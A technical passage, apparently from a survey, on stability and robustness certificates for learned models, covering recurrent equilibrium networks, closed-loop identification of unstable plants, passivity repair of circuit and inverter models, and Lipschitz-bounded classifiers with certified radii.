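The neuron outputs w appear on both sides of the second equation, so the model has to solve for them at each step. If D₁₁ has nonzero entries only below its diagonal, each neuron depends only on earlier ones and the model can compute the outputs in order. Ordinary deep networks are a special case of this structure.

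The condition for contraction is Tobenkin and colleagues' block matrix with one more row and column for the neurons. *Contraction-Based Methods for Stable Identification and Robust Machine Learning* (2021) points out that the same condition guarantees a unique solution for w. Instead of searching for weights that make this matrix positive definite, Revay and colleagues start with the matrix and derive the weights from it:

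1. Choose any matrix X, with no restrictions.
2. Compute H = XᵀX + εI for a small positive ε. This is always positive definite.
3. Divide H into blocks and read off P, F and the weights that connect the neurons to the state.
4. Choose E so that E + Eᵀ − P equals the first block, then compute A = E⁻¹F.

With one state and no neurons, H has diagonal entries h₁ and h₂ and an off-diagonal entry f, and the recipe gives A = 2f/(h₁ + h₂). Because H is positive definite, |f| is less than √(h₁h₂), which is at most (h₁ + h₂)/2, so |A| is below 1 for every X. Setting h₁ = h₂ and varying f gives every value of A between −1 and 1, so in this case the construction excludes no stable model. Ordinary gradient descent can then train X, along with the remaining weights, which do not affect contraction.

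RENs include all stable linear systems, all deep feedforward networks, stable Wiener and Hammerstein models, and all the families of contracting recurrent networks that the developers of RENs knew of. Every contracting REN also has a finite Lipschitz constant from input sequence to output sequence, and a variant of the recipe lets the engineer set a limit on it. However, the proof uses the same weighting P in every state, so RENs exclude models that contract only when the weighting changes from state to state.

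Others have built on the certificate. Zhang, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *Robustly Invertible Nonlinear Dynamics and the BiLipREN*, construct RENs whose inverses also contract, so a user can recover the input from a disturbed output with a bounded error. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, uses the learned P to shrink a trained REN. The smaller model keeps the same contraction rate however many states he removes, even if it no longer fits the data, so a stability certificate does not show that a model is accurate.

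### Accuracy on benchmarks

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on vibration data from an F-16 fighter. A shaker on the wing vibrates the aircraft, and the model predicts the readings of three accelerometers. They gave every model about 118,000 parameters, trained it on four experiments and tested it on three others. With a loose Lipschitz limit or none, the REN had a slightly lower test error than an LSTM, a standard recurrent network with no stability constraint. An earlier family of contracting networks had an error of 24%, compared with 16% for the REN. Much of the accuracy those earlier networks lost therefore came from their construction rather than from contraction itself.

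Limiting the Lipschitz constant reduced accuracy more. The table shows results for the version of the REN that computes its neurons in order. The middle column gives the largest sensitivity that a search over inputs found.

| Permitted Lipschitz constant | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| No set limit | 91.0 | 16.2% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
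| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |

At a limit of 10, the search found a sensitivity of 8.8, so the certificate is nearly exact and its conservatism explains little of the loss of accuracy. Most of the loss probably comes from the limit itself, since the most accurate model has a sensitivity of at least 91. At a limit of 100, the gap between the limit and the sensitivity found is wider. The certificate may be loose there, or the search may have missed the worst inputs.

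The F-16 result is consistent with Sivaranjani and colleagues' view that a constraint helps on new data if the system satisfies it. A vibrating airframe loses energy to damping, so stability is a reasonable assumption, but nothing suggests that its response has a Lipschitz constant of 10. The unconstrained networks were also far more sensitive to small adversarial perturbations, which changed their outputs by 290 and 980 times the size of the perturbation, compared with 37 and 8.6 times for two RENs with Lipschitz limits.

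The REN's other drawback is computing time, which has fallen sharply. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) removes D₁₁, so there is no equation to solve, and replaces the individual activation functions with a deep network whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. It parameterises the linear part so that the gain around the loop is below 1. A disturbance therefore shrinks each time it travels round the loop, which is the idea behind the small-gain theorem.

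This test seems very conservative because it uses only the network's Lipschitz constant. Barbara and colleagues argue that learning both parts together makes up for much of this. For example, the model x⁺ = 0.5x − max(0, x) fails the test when 0.5x is the linear part and the ReLU is the network, because the loop gain is 2. The same model can be written as x⁺ = −½|x|, with the absolute value as the network. This form passes because its gain is ½. Training can find it because the split between the two parts isn't fixed.

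With similar numbers of parameters, R2DNs ran between 14.5 and 45.7 times faster than RENs on a graphics processor. On the F-16 task, one time step took 12.6 microseconds instead of 283. R2DNs were slightly less accurate on that task and at classifying CIFAR-10 images presented one pixel at a time, but more accurate at estimating a hidden state. Both models are contracting by construction, so these differences come from the network's form and training, not from the guarantee.

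### When the plant is not stable

All of this assumes that the constraint is true of the system, or close enough. Meroi, Boroujeni and colleagues (2026) studied a case where it is badly wrong, in *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*. Their plant is

x⁺ = 3x + tanh(x) + u.

A deviation of 0.1, left alone, grows to about 1,500 in eight steps. The lower bound from the clipped-line example limits how accurate a stable surrogate can be. A one-state model that contracts at every step has a slope below 1, so its prediction of the next state must be off by at least 2.76 somewhere on the interval from −1 to 1.

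One can sometimes avoid the problem by constraining something other than the plant. Revay and colleagues did this for a simulated reaction–diffusion process, whose trajectories from different starting states do not converge. They trained a contracting observer, a model that estimates the full state from a single measurement in the middle. If the observer reproduces the plant's next step whenever its estimate is correct, then the true trajectory is one of the observer's trajectories, and all the others converge to it because the observer is contracting. If each step is wrong by at most ρ, the final error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α), times a factor that depends on P. With ρ = 0.01, α = 0.9 and a factor of 4, this bound is 0.8. Training on samples does not by itself prove that the one-step error is small everywhere.

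Another option is to require only that the plant and its controller be stable together. *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability* (2023) does this by applying Manek and Kolter's projection to a learned plant combined with a learned controller. Meroi and colleagues do something similar for a plant that already has a known controller. Engineers can collect data from an unstable plant only while a controller is stabilizing it, so they know that the closed loop, meaning the plant and controller together, is stable. In their experiment, Meroi and colleagues use the controller u = −3.5y + 0.3 tanh(y), where y is the measured state, and add a random excitation r to the controller's output.

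The researchers compared four training strategies, with 40 runs of each. Direct output error trains an ordinary recurrent network to predict the plant's output from the input recorded during the experiment. Closed-loop output error trains the same kind of network while it is connected to the known controller. The other two strategies train models that use the paper's own parameterisation, internal controller identification (ICI), either directly on the recorded input or indirectly on the excitation r. The ordinary networks had more capacity than the ICI models and extra safeguards against diverging during training.

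| Strategy | Runs in which the controller failed to stabilise the model | Recovers the plant's instability |
|---|---|---|
| Direct output error | 10 of 40 | No |
| Closed-loop output error | 1 of 40 | Yes |
| Direct ICI | 0 of 40 | No |
| Indirect ICI | 0 of 40 | Yes |

Direct training fails because it simulates each candidate model without the controller. An unstable candidate diverges unless it is almost exactly right, so the safeguarded training produces a stable model that misses the instability. The controller can then destabilise this model, because a controller strong enough for the unstable plant can be too strong for a stable one. For example, if the model were x⁺ = 0.2x + u, the controller would multiply small deviations by −3 at each step.

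ICI avoids the first failure by building a copy of the known controller K into the model. The model's output is ŷ = S(u − K(ŷ)), where S is a trainable system that is stable by construction, such as a REN. When the real controller supplies u = K(ŷ) + r, the two controller terms cancel and leave ŷ = S(r), which is stable. Measurement noise prevents exact cancellation, but its effect stays bounded.

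The model without the controller can still be unstable. For small deviations, the plant is x⁺ = 4x + u and the controller is u = −3.2x + r, so the closed loop is x⁺ = 0.8x + r. Indirect training only has to fit this stable relation between r and the output, so no simulation diverges during training. Substituting r = u + 3.2x then removes the effect of the controller and gives the unstable plant, x⁺ = 4x + u. Indirect ICI avoids the second failure in this way.

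Meroi and colleagues prove that the class contains every plant the controller stabilises and no others, provided the controller is stable and has a bounded response to changes in its input. That condition rules out controllers that accumulate past errors, which are common in industry. In practice S also has a finite number of parameters, so a trained model covers only part of the class.

In the table, direct ICI's certificate held in all 40 runs, yet every model was wrong about the plant. A second experiment, on a simulated robot that is stable without its controller, shows how easily a test can miss this kind of error. The fit score is 100 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than the average output. With weak excitation and no noise, direct ICI scored 95.3 with the controller connected but −27.6 without it. Indirect ICI scored 96.5 and 64.4, respectively. The two methods used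 the same type of network, so the difference comes from the training signal.

The ordinary networks did even worse without the controller, at −136 and −170. But they were LSTMs and the ICI models used a different architecture, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to the stability constraint. With heavy measurement noise, indirect ICI did much better without the controller, at 60.9 against −7.0 for direct ICI, but direct ICI did better with it, at 87.8 against 82.7.

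## Passivity and dissipativity

A model that is stable on its own can become unstable when an engineer connects it to something else. Meroi and colleagues prevent this by building a known controller into the model, but a firm that supplies a model of a connector or a wind turbine usually doesn't know what the customer will attach to it. Passivity suits this situation because no loop of passive parts can generate energy.

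### Why passive parts stay stable together

Passivity concerns systems whose input u and output y multiply to give power, such as a voltage and a current, or a force and a velocity. The system is passive if its state x has a storage function V(x) ≥ 0 that never grows by more than the energy supplied:

V(x(T)) − V(x(0)) ≤ ∫₀ᵀ u(t) y(t) dt.

For a mass m on a spring of stiffness k with damping b, the mechanical energy ½kx² + ½mv² is a storage function, where x is the position and v the velocity. Under a force u, this energy changes at a rate of uv − bv², which is at most uv.

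A linear system can be tested for passivity without a storage function. Its transfer function G(s), evaluated at s = jω, gives the size and phase of its response to a sine wave of angular frequency ω. An input wave of unit amplitude delivers an average power of ½ Re G(jω) to the system. The system is passive exactly when G is "positive real", meaning that G has no poles in the right half-plane, Re G(jω) is never negative, and any poles on the imaginary axis are simple with positive residues, like those of an ideal resonator.

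Whether a system is passive depends on which output is measured. If an engineer records the position of the mass instead of its velocity, the response becomes 1/(ms² + bs + k), whose real part is negative above the natural frequency √(k/m). Forcing a model of those data to be passive would make it wrong, even though the spring creates no energy.

When two passive systems are connected in a feedback loop, the first system's output y₁ is the second's input, and the first system's input is an outside signal r minus the second's output y₂. The internal terms cancel in the total power supplied to the two systems, (r − y₂)y₁ + y₁y₂ = ry₁, so V₁ + V₂ is a storage function for the whole loop. Without an outside signal, the stored energy cannot rise, but it may not fall either, and an ideal inductor and capacitor can oscillate forever. If both systems are linear and strictly passive, meaning passive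 with a margin, every disturbance dies out.

This argument does not limit the gain. Two copies of 100/(s+1) in a loop have a loop gain of 10,000 at low frequency, yet the closed loop is stable, with poles at −1 ± 100j. It would fail the small-gain test behind the R2DN networks, which requires a loop gain below 1.

### Two meanings of "dissipative"

Dissipativity replaces the supplied power uy with another function of input and output, usually Qy² + 2Syu + Ru² (with matrices Q, S and R when there are several signals). Setting Q = R = 0 and S = ½ gives passivity. Setting Q = −1, S = 0 and R = γ² limits the energy of the output to γ² times the energy of the input, plus whatever the system had stored at the start. An incremental version applies the inequality to the difference between two trajectories. With the second setting of Q, S and R, it gives the kind of Lipschitz bound used for RENs.

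Researchers who study chaos commonly use "dissipative" in a different sense, for a system whose trajectories all end up in a bounded region and stay there. Neither property implies the other. Take x′ = x − x³ + u with output x. Without an input, every trajectory ends up at −1, 0 or 1, so the system is dissipative in the chaos sense. But a constant input of −0.375 holds the state at 0.5, where the supplied power is −0.1875, so the system gives out energy forever and is not passive. The integrator x′ = u with output x is passive, with V = ½x², but without an input it stays wherever it starts, so no bounded region captures all its trajectories. A proof that a learned model is dissipative in the chaos sense therefore gives no guarantee about connecting it to other parts.

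### The cost when the original is not passive

Consider G(s) = 1/(s+1)³, three identical lags in series. Its real part at frequency ω is (1 − 3ω²)/(1 + ω²)³, which reaches its minimum of −0.25 at ω = 1. A passive model has a nonnegative real part at every frequency, so its error at ω = 1 must be at least 0.25. The model G + 0.25 attains this bound, because adding 0.25 makes the real part nonnegative at every frequency.

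With one lag, the real part is never negative, so requiring passivity adds no error. With two lags, the real part falls to −0.125 at ω = √3, so the added error is 0.125. With n lags, it is cosⁿ⁺¹(π/(n+1)), which is 0.35 for four lags and approaches 1 as n grows. A model that always outputs zero has an error of 1, since G(0) = 1.

This loss comes from the limit itself, the first of the four costs. It is also a sign that a proof about the model would be misleading. Under feedback with a constant gain k, the real system G is unstable for k above 8, but the passive model G + 0.25 is stable for every positive k. A proof that the model is stable at k = 10 would therefore be valid, even though the real system is unstable at that gain.

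Adding s/(2(s+1)²) to G, instead of 0.25, also attains the bound. The real part becomes (1 − ω²)²/(1 + ω²)³, which is never negative. The error is again 0.25 at ω = 1, but it approaches zero at very low and very high frequencies. Below ω = 0.1 it is at most 0.05, while the error of G + 0.25 is 0.25 at all frequencies. Engineers who repair models therefore have to decide which frequencies matter.

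### Three ways to repair a linear model

Passivity repair has its longest history in circuit simulation. Devices such as connectors and chip packages are passive, but the models fitted to them often are not. Grivet-Talocia (2017), in *A Perturbation Scheme for Passivity Verification and Enforcement of Parameterized Macromodels*, explains that the true response is usually not a ratio of polynomials, so a fit of finite order leaves some error, which can be enough to destroy passivity. The usual repair keeps the poles, which determine stability, and adjusts the other coefficients.

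The first method uses a linear matrix inequality. For a model x′ = Ax + Bu, y = Cx + Du, it looks for a positive definite matrix P such that

[ AᵀP + PA, PB − Cᵀ ; BᵀP − C, −D − Dᵀ ] ⪯ 0.

Then ½xᵀPx is a storage function. With A and B fixed, P and C enter linearly, so a convex solver can find the smallest change to C that makes the model passive. The drawback is the size of P. A model with nine ports and 26 poles per port has 234 states, so P has 27,495 separate entries, while the repair adjusts only 2,106 coefficients.

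A method that needs less computation finds the frequencies with the worst violations, imposes the constraint only at those frequencies, and repeats until a check over all frequencies finds no violations. Suppose the engineer repairs the three-lag model G by adding c/(s+1), which leaves its poles unchanged. With c = 0.5, the real part rises to exactly zero at ω = 1 but is still negative between ω = 1 and ω = √3. A second round has to raise c to 0.5625.

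The third method locates the violations without sampling. It builds a Hamiltonian matrix from A, B, C and D. The purely imaginary eigenvalues of this matrix mark the frequencies where the model crosses the boundary of passivity. In the half-repaired example, the crossings are at 1 and √3. The algorithm changes the coefficients to move these eigenvalues. As c rises to 0.5625, the two crossings meet at about 1.29, and they disappear when c is larger. This problem is not convex, and the iteration can fail to converge. Grivet-Talocia extends the eigenvalue test to models that also depend on a design parameter, such as a length. The test then covers all frequencies, but only at the parameter values that an adaptive search selects.

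### When the repair ruins the fit

The standard comparison of these methods, now mainly of historical interest, is *A Comparative Study of Passivity Enforcement Schemes for Linear Lumped Macromodels* (Grivet-Talocia and Ubolli, 2008). It tested them on six connectors, packages and circuit-board structures, each described by the waves that enter and leave its ports. A model in this form is passive if its largest singular value never exceeds 1, which means that it never sends out more energy than it receives.

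One package model was meant for frequencies up to 2 GHz, but its largest singular value exceeded 2 near 4.2 GHz. The repairs that minimised the change to the model over all frequencies ruined its accuracy below 2 GHz, because they altered the useful part of the fit to preserve the meaningless response near 4.2 GHz. One variant avoided this by minimising the error against the original data, which stopped at 2 GHz. All the methods became accurate when Grivet-Talocia and Ubolli applied a low-pass filter to the error measure, so that changes above 2 GHz hardly counted.

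The same pattern appeared in several larger models. A connector with a moderate violation just outside its band needed no filter. Another package had responses that ranged over several orders of magnitude, and the repair spoiled the small ones until relative error replaced absolute error as the measure. Most of the accuracy loss in these cases therefore came from the error measure, not from passivity. Because of computing limits, the matrix-inequality method could handle only the smallest of the six models.

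A good error measure also has to account for what the customer connects. Suppose a one-port device reflects 98% of an incoming wave and the model reflects 99%. With a reference resistance of 1 ohm, a reflected fraction S corresponds to an impedance of (1 + S)/(1 − S) ohms, so the device has an impedance of 99 ohms and the model 199. Both are passive, but a 1% error in the reflected fraction is a 101% error in the impedance.

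In *Improving robustness to termination conditions in passivity enforcement of rational macromodels*, Carlucci, Bradde and Grivet-Talocia (2024) show that ordinary repair causes errors of this kind in models of power-supply networks for electronic systems. In one five-port example, the repaired model matched the wave data well, but its impedance was so wrong that they call the model practically useless for simulating a whole system. In the worst case, a passive load multiplies the error by 1/(1 − σ), where σ is the device's largest singular value, so a nearly lossless device with σ = 0.99 can magnify errors a hundredfold.

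Their remedy changes only the quantity that the repair minimises. They compute the signals that would enter the device under a set of expected loads, then penalise changes in the model's response to those signals. In one test they used 20 random capacitor loads for the repair and 2,000 others to check it, and the new method gave a consistently lower error. It took 26 seconds instead of 11 in that case, and the difference was smaller in two others. On a nine-port problem, the matrix-inequality method took 1,480 seconds instead of 8.4 and made no appreciable difference to the result.

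The proof guarantees stability for every passive load, but accuracy depends on the actual load resembling the ones used in the repair.

### A neural repair without a storage function

Xu and Sivaranjani (2023), in *Learning Dissipative Neural Dynamical Systems*, apply the idea of repair to neural networks. They train an ordinary network to predict the rate of change of the state and input, then change its weights as little as possible to satisfy a matrix inequality. They then freeze the weights and retrain the biases to recover the fit. Retraining the biases is safe because the inequality concerns the difference between two trajectories, and the biases cancel in that difference.

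They tested this on a Duffing oscillator, a mass on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. The network had 128 weights, and the repair moved them by a total distance of 1.44. After the bias adjustment, the model closely matched the true trajectory.

The inequality itself does not establish passivity, however. Their definition requires

QΔy² + 2SΔyΔu + RΔu² ≥ 0

at every instant, for all pairs of outputs and inputs, and it contains no storage function. For passivity this means that Δy·Δu can never be negative. Consider x′ = −x + u with output x, which is incrementally passive with V = ½(Δx)². If one copy has state 1 and input −1, and another has state 0 and input 0, then Δy·Δu = −1. The first copy is simply returning energy it had stored. A rule that forbids this would prevent a compressed spring from ever pushing back.

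The output in their setting is the state, so it can take any value independently of the input. The inequality must therefore hold for every vector (Δy, Δu), which requires the supply matrix, with Q and R on its diagonal and S off it, to be positive semidefinite. The matrix for passivity has eigenvalues of ½ and −½, so no system can meet the condition. If the supply matrix is positive semidefinite, every system meets the condition, including unstable ones. In both cases, the condition fails to separate passive systems from others.

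Their theorem also forces the supply matrix to be positive semidefinite, because it makes the supply term at least as large as a nonnegative quantity for every possible difference at the network's input. But the supply matrix in their reported solution, with S = 0.5I and Q and R both about −0.00001I, has eigenvalues close to 0.5 and −0.5, so it cannot satisfy the theorem as printed. The repaired network might still be passive, but the paper does not prove it. Changing the weights first and then the biases is still sound, provided the inequality includes a storage function.

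### Neural models that are passive by construction

*Learning Dissipative Dynamics with Dissipativity-by-Construction Discrete-Time Neural Networks* (Luong and Moon, 2026) uses the storage function ΔxᵀPΔx, which may grow from one time step to the next by no more than the supply for that step. As with RENs, a fixed procedure turns freely trained matrices into P and weights that satisfy this bound.

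In discrete time, the output must also depend directly on the current input, as Luong and Moon (2026) note in *Data-driven discrete-time deep neural network-based modeling for dissipative systems*. For passivity, this is because a model whose output depends only on its state has zero output at rest. An input then supplies no energy but still sets the model moving, so the model gains energy that was not supplied.

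Changing the output can fix this, as the example of a unit mass shows. Over a step of length h, a force u changes the mass's velocity from v to v + hu and raises its kinetic energy by hu(v + hu/2). If the output is v, the energy gained exceeds the recorded supply, huv. The two are equal if the output is instead v + hu/2, the average velocity during the step. The drawback is that this output differs from the sampled velocity by hu/2, although the difference shrinks as the steps get shorter.

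Luong and Moon compared their constrained network with an ordinary one on a mass-spring-damper system and on two robot arms, one with two joints and one with three. The table gives mean prediction errors in hundredths, with the ordinary network first.

| System | 100 samples, noisy | 100 samples, clean | 200 samples, noisy | 200 samples, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and spring | 38.9 / 14.3 | 11.1 / 8.2 | 5.0 / 4.4 | 2.5 / 3.1 |
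| Two-joint arm | 32.8 / 15.3 | 23.2 / 14.7 | 10.3 / 11.2 | 7.0 / 11.0 |
| Three-joint arm | 20.0 / 6.9 | 10.3 / 5.8 | 5.3 / 6.0 | 2.4 / 5.8 |

The constraint helped in all six cases with 100 samples but hurt in five of them with 200. On clean data from the three-joint arm, doubling the samples cut the ordinary network's error by three quarters but left the constrained network's error almost unchanged, so neither noise nor a shortage of data can explain that error. Passivity in continuous time cannot explain it either, because the real systems are passive. The extra term in the output may contribute, and so may the recipe, which scales all the neurons by a single number large enough for the worst of them. The table does not separate these two causes.

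The test systems were also easy. The equations given for both arms have constant mass, damping and stiffness matrices, which makes them linear, whereas a real arm's inertia changes as it bends. To show that the ordinary network was not passive, Luong and Moon checked it using the true system's energy as the storage function, but a network that fails this check could still be passive with a different storage function.

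Speed is a clearer advantage. Training on the mass-spring system took about eight minutes, compared with 6.3 hours for an earlier method that projects a continuous-time network onto the set of dissipative networks. The faster method also had lower error.

Mechanical systems allow a less restrictive construction. *Dissipative Lagrangian Neural Networks for the Interpretable Modelling of Passive Mechanical Systems* (Seabourne and Cicirello, 2026) trains networks to produce a mass matrix M(q), a potential energy and a damping matrix D(q, q̇), where q is the position and q̇ the velocity. The equations of motion follow from the energy in the usual way, with an extra force −Dq̇. The construction keeps M and D positive definite, so the learned energy is a storage function and the extra force removes energy whenever the system is moving.

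They prove that −Dq̇ can represent every force that depends on the current position and velocity, opposes the motion and vanishes at rest. The form of the damping term therefore excludes very little, though it does leave out friction with memory, such as the extra force needed to start a stuck joint moving.

Seabourne and Cicirello tested the model on measurements from a real double pendulum and a six-joint industrial robot. It predicted better than earlier networks based on the same mechanics and was competitive with an unconstrained network. The benefits were largest when data were scarce. Luong and Moon's construction cannot represent the double pendulum, which is chaotic, because their incremental storage function cannot grow under equal inputs, so two nearby trajectories can never move far apart. Ordinary passivity limits the energy of each trajectory but not the distance between two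 of them. However, Seabourne and Cicirello's guarantee applies to a differential equation, and a numerical solver that takes coarse steps can still add energy.

### The relative-degree limit

Solar farms, wind turbines and batteries feed the grid through inverters, whose control software sets the voltage and frequency. Grid operators want to certify each inverter separately, because the network keeps changing and they cannot test every arrangement. In *Relative-Degree Wall Restricts Passivity-Based Stability Analysis in Inverter-Dominant Grids*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that standard passivity certificates cannot provide this separate certification for detailed inverter models.

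Their argument uses the relative degree of a transfer function, which is its number of poles minus its number of zeros. Each unit of relative degree adds 90° of phase lag at high frequencies. The real part becomes negative once the lag passes 90°, which passivity rules out, so a passive transfer function has a relative degree between −1 and 1. The matrix inequality gives the same result. If D = 0, it forces PB = Cᵀ, so CB = BᵀPB is positive. The response at high frequencies is approximately CB/s, so it must fall off as 1/s. Peng and colleagues use the matrix version for devices with several inputs and outputs.

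A detailed inverter model is a chain of stages whose relative degrees add up: a loop that sets the voltage from the measured power, a voltage loop, a current loop and further lags. A model that keeps only the slow outer loop has a relative degree of 1 or 2, and each faster stage adds another. Some existing certificates multiply the device's transfer function by s, which removes one degree and raises the limit on the device's relative degree to 2. For a device with a relative degree of 3 or more, no storage function can provide a certificate of this type.

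Passivity at low frequencies alone does not guarantee stability. Peng and colleagues simulate the same inverter on two networks. Both cases are passive at low frequencies, but only one is stable. Their count is still useful in practice because it lets an engineer quickly rule out a search that cannot succeed, although a device that passes the count may still not be passive.

### Multipliers that vary with frequency

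The limit applies to certificates that use fixed multipliers. The three-lag example shows what a frequency-dependent multiplier can do. With a constant gain k in the loop, the closed-loop poles solve 1/G(s) + k = 0. On the imaginary axis, the real part of the left side is 1 − 3ω² + k, which is negative at high frequencies for every k. The plain test therefore cannot certify the loop for any k, although the loop is stable for k < 8.

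Dividing both terms by s(s+1) does not move the poles, but the equation becomes

(s+1)²/s + k/(s(s+1)) = 0,

and the real part is now 2 − k/(1 + ω²). For k < 2 it is positive at every nonzero frequency, and at zero frequency the original equation gives 1 + k, which is not zero either. No pole can therefore reach the imaginary axis as k rises from 0 to 2, and the loop stays stable. A multiplier chosen freely at each frequency would certify the whole range up to 8. It only has to rotate the line between 1/G(jω) and 1/G(jω) + k into the right half-plane, which is possible as long as that line does not pass through zero.

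Peng and colleagues use the same idea to raise their limit from 2 to 4. They choose a multiplier that roughly cancels the voltage and current loops, and use it to certify a device of relative degree 3. Models with still more detail would need a different definition of passivity.

Gorbunov, Chen and colleagues had already built such multipliers for inverters in *Dynamic Passivity Multipliers for Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates of Converter-Dominated Grids* (2026). They describe each device and power line by its admittance, the ratio of current to voltage, and search for one multiplier that makes all the admittances look passive. The multiplier is used only in the analysis, so the inverters' software doesn't have to change.

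A test with one inverter and one line varied two "droop" settings, which control how strongly frequency and voltage respond to changes in power. An earlier hand-made multiplier certified only frequency droops of up to 0.6%. The new one, a sixth-order filter, certified most of the stable settings between 1% and 5%. Inverters with certified settings were then placed at random in a standard 39-bus test grid, and all 50 arrangements were stable.

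These results are consistent with the relative-degree argument, which concerns high frequencies, because the obstacle they overcome is at low frequencies. In *Plug-and-Play Stability Certificates Compliant with Black-Box Models of Devices*, Vorobev, Gorbunov and colleagues (2026) show that their inverter model is passive at high frequencies but not at low ones, whatever the droop settings. Their model includes a coupling inductor at the terminals, and the current through an inductor falls off like 1/s, so the relative degree from voltage to current is 1. Peng and colleagues instead follow the path from power to voltage through the control loops. Whether a detailed inverter exceeds the relative-degree limit therefore depends partly on which signals the engineer treats as input and output.

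Vorobev and colleagues need only a table of admittances by frequency, which a manufacturer can measure without revealing its software. They divide the frequency range into segments and use a constant multiplier in each. Going from two segments to three considerably enlarged the certified range of settings. At each of three settings near the edge of the certified range, they tested 200 random placements of ten inverters, and all were stable. At a frequency droop of 5% and a voltage droop of 1%, outside the certified range, 192 of 200 placements were unstable.

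Random tests alone would be a poor substitute for the certificate, because there are more than 20 million ways to place the ten inverters and unstable placements become rare near the true boundary. Vorobev and colleagues may therefore have missed unstable cases closer to the certified range, so the gap between that range and the settings where they first found one is only an upper limit on how conservative the certificate is.

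The certificate also has limits. Vorobev and colleagues compute each multiplier from 100 sampled frequencies per segment, so a strict proof would also have to cover the frequencies in between. Both methods use linear models, which restricts the guarantee to small disturbances around one operating point. Because all devices share one multiplier, a single device that fails the test can invalidate the certificate for the grid. The filter that Gorbunov and colleagues found meets the passivity condition with no margin for errors in the inverter model.

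## Lipschitz bounds in classification

A classifier computes a score for each class and picks the highest-scoring class. It keeps no state between inputs, so errors cannot build up as they do in a dynamic model, but a tiny change to an image can still raise a wrong class's score above the right one's. A Lipschitz bound limits how fast the scores can change as the image changes. The proof for each input takes almost no computation, because the engineer only has to run the network once to get the scores.

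### The certified radius

Write F(x) for the list of scores, L for its Lipschitz constant in Euclidean distance, and M(x) for the margin, which is the gap between the two highest scores. Subtracting one score from another means multiplying the list by a vector that has one entry of 1, one of −1 and zeros elsewhere. This vector has length √2, so when the input moves by r, the difference between two scores changes by at most √2·L·r. The winning class therefore stays ahead for every change smaller than

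R(x) = M(x) / (√2·L).

Suppose L = 1 and the scores are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.283. The smallest change that removes the first score's lead lowers it by 0.2 and raises the second by 0.2, which moves the list of scores by √(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.283. With L = 1, the scores cannot move that far unless the input moves at least as far. With L = 100, the same scores would give a radius of 0.0028.

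As Brau and colleagues stress, the certificate proves that a decision is stable, not that it is correct. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts an image only if the network classifies it correctly and the certified radius is large enough. With pixel values between 0 and 1, the usual radii for CIFAR-10 are 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255 (0.14, 0.28 and 0.42). These are small changes. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, 36/255 shifts each by about two thirds of one brightness level out of 255. For ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, researchers also use a radius of 1, which allows about the same change per value on a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

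### Why multiplying layer bounds usually fails

The Lipschitz constant of a network is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies by a matrix, the constant is the matrix's spectral norm. The product is easy to compute, but in ordinary networks it is usually far too large, because each norm measures only a layer's greatest stretch, and different layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 2 and 0.5, and the next multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. With ten such pairs, the true constant is still 1, but the bound is about a million.

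Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, collect reports of bounds that are too large by factors ranging from 100 to more than 10²⁰. Activation functions contribute to the excess. If one neuron computes y = ReLU(1000x) and the next computes ReLU(−1000y), the output is always zero, but the product bound is 1000 × 1000, or a million. The bound also depends on how the weights are scaled. Dividing the weights that enter a ReLU by 100 and multiplying those that leave it by 100 changes the bound without changing the network's output. On a small handwritten-digit network, Kuang and colleagues lowered the bound from 26.8 to 21.9 in 31 seconds just by rebalancing the weights this way. A semidefinite program, which also uses the fact that ReLU never slopes downwards, gave a bound of 17.9 in nearly five minutes.

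Orthogonal layers remove the problem of alignment because an orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so it stretches no direction more than any other. Kuang and colleagues prove a version of the converse for chains of square linear layers that together compute the identity. In such a chain, the product bound equals the true Lipschitz constant of 1 only if every layer stretches all directions equally.

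Capping the spectral norm at 1 would also make the product bound valid, but it allows a layer to shrink some directions. *LipSSD* (2026), which builds an object detector from Lipschitz layers, keeps all the singular values (the stretching factors of a matrix) close to 1 because small ones weaken the gradients used in training. Small singular values also weaken the margins. If each of 32 layers shrinks a direction to 90% of its size, that direction ends up at 3% of its original size, while the certificate is still computed with a constant of 1.

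The activation function should preserve lengths as well. ReLU sets negative values to zero, so designers often use the absolute value or MaxMin, which sorts the neuron outputs in pairs.

### Three ways to build the layers

The one-matrix example at the start used the orthogonality penalty, which pulls every singular value towards 1. Brau and colleagues show that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is identical to a step of a classical algorithm for finding the nearest orthogonal matrix. The step replaces each singular value s with s(1.5 − 0.5s²), so a value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999 in successive steps. But during training, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality, and only a few such steps are practical per update. The layers end up only nearly orthogonal, so the engineer still has to compute an upper bound on their norms before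 certifying anything.

Parameterised layers meet the limit for every setting of their free weights θ. The Cayley formula from the same example gives an exactly orthogonal matrix but requires a matrix inverse at each training step. Convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image, are harder to parameterise this way because the equivalent matrix is enormous. A Fourier transform splits that matrix into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley formula can be applied to each separately. Every such layer then has to transform its input and transform the result back.

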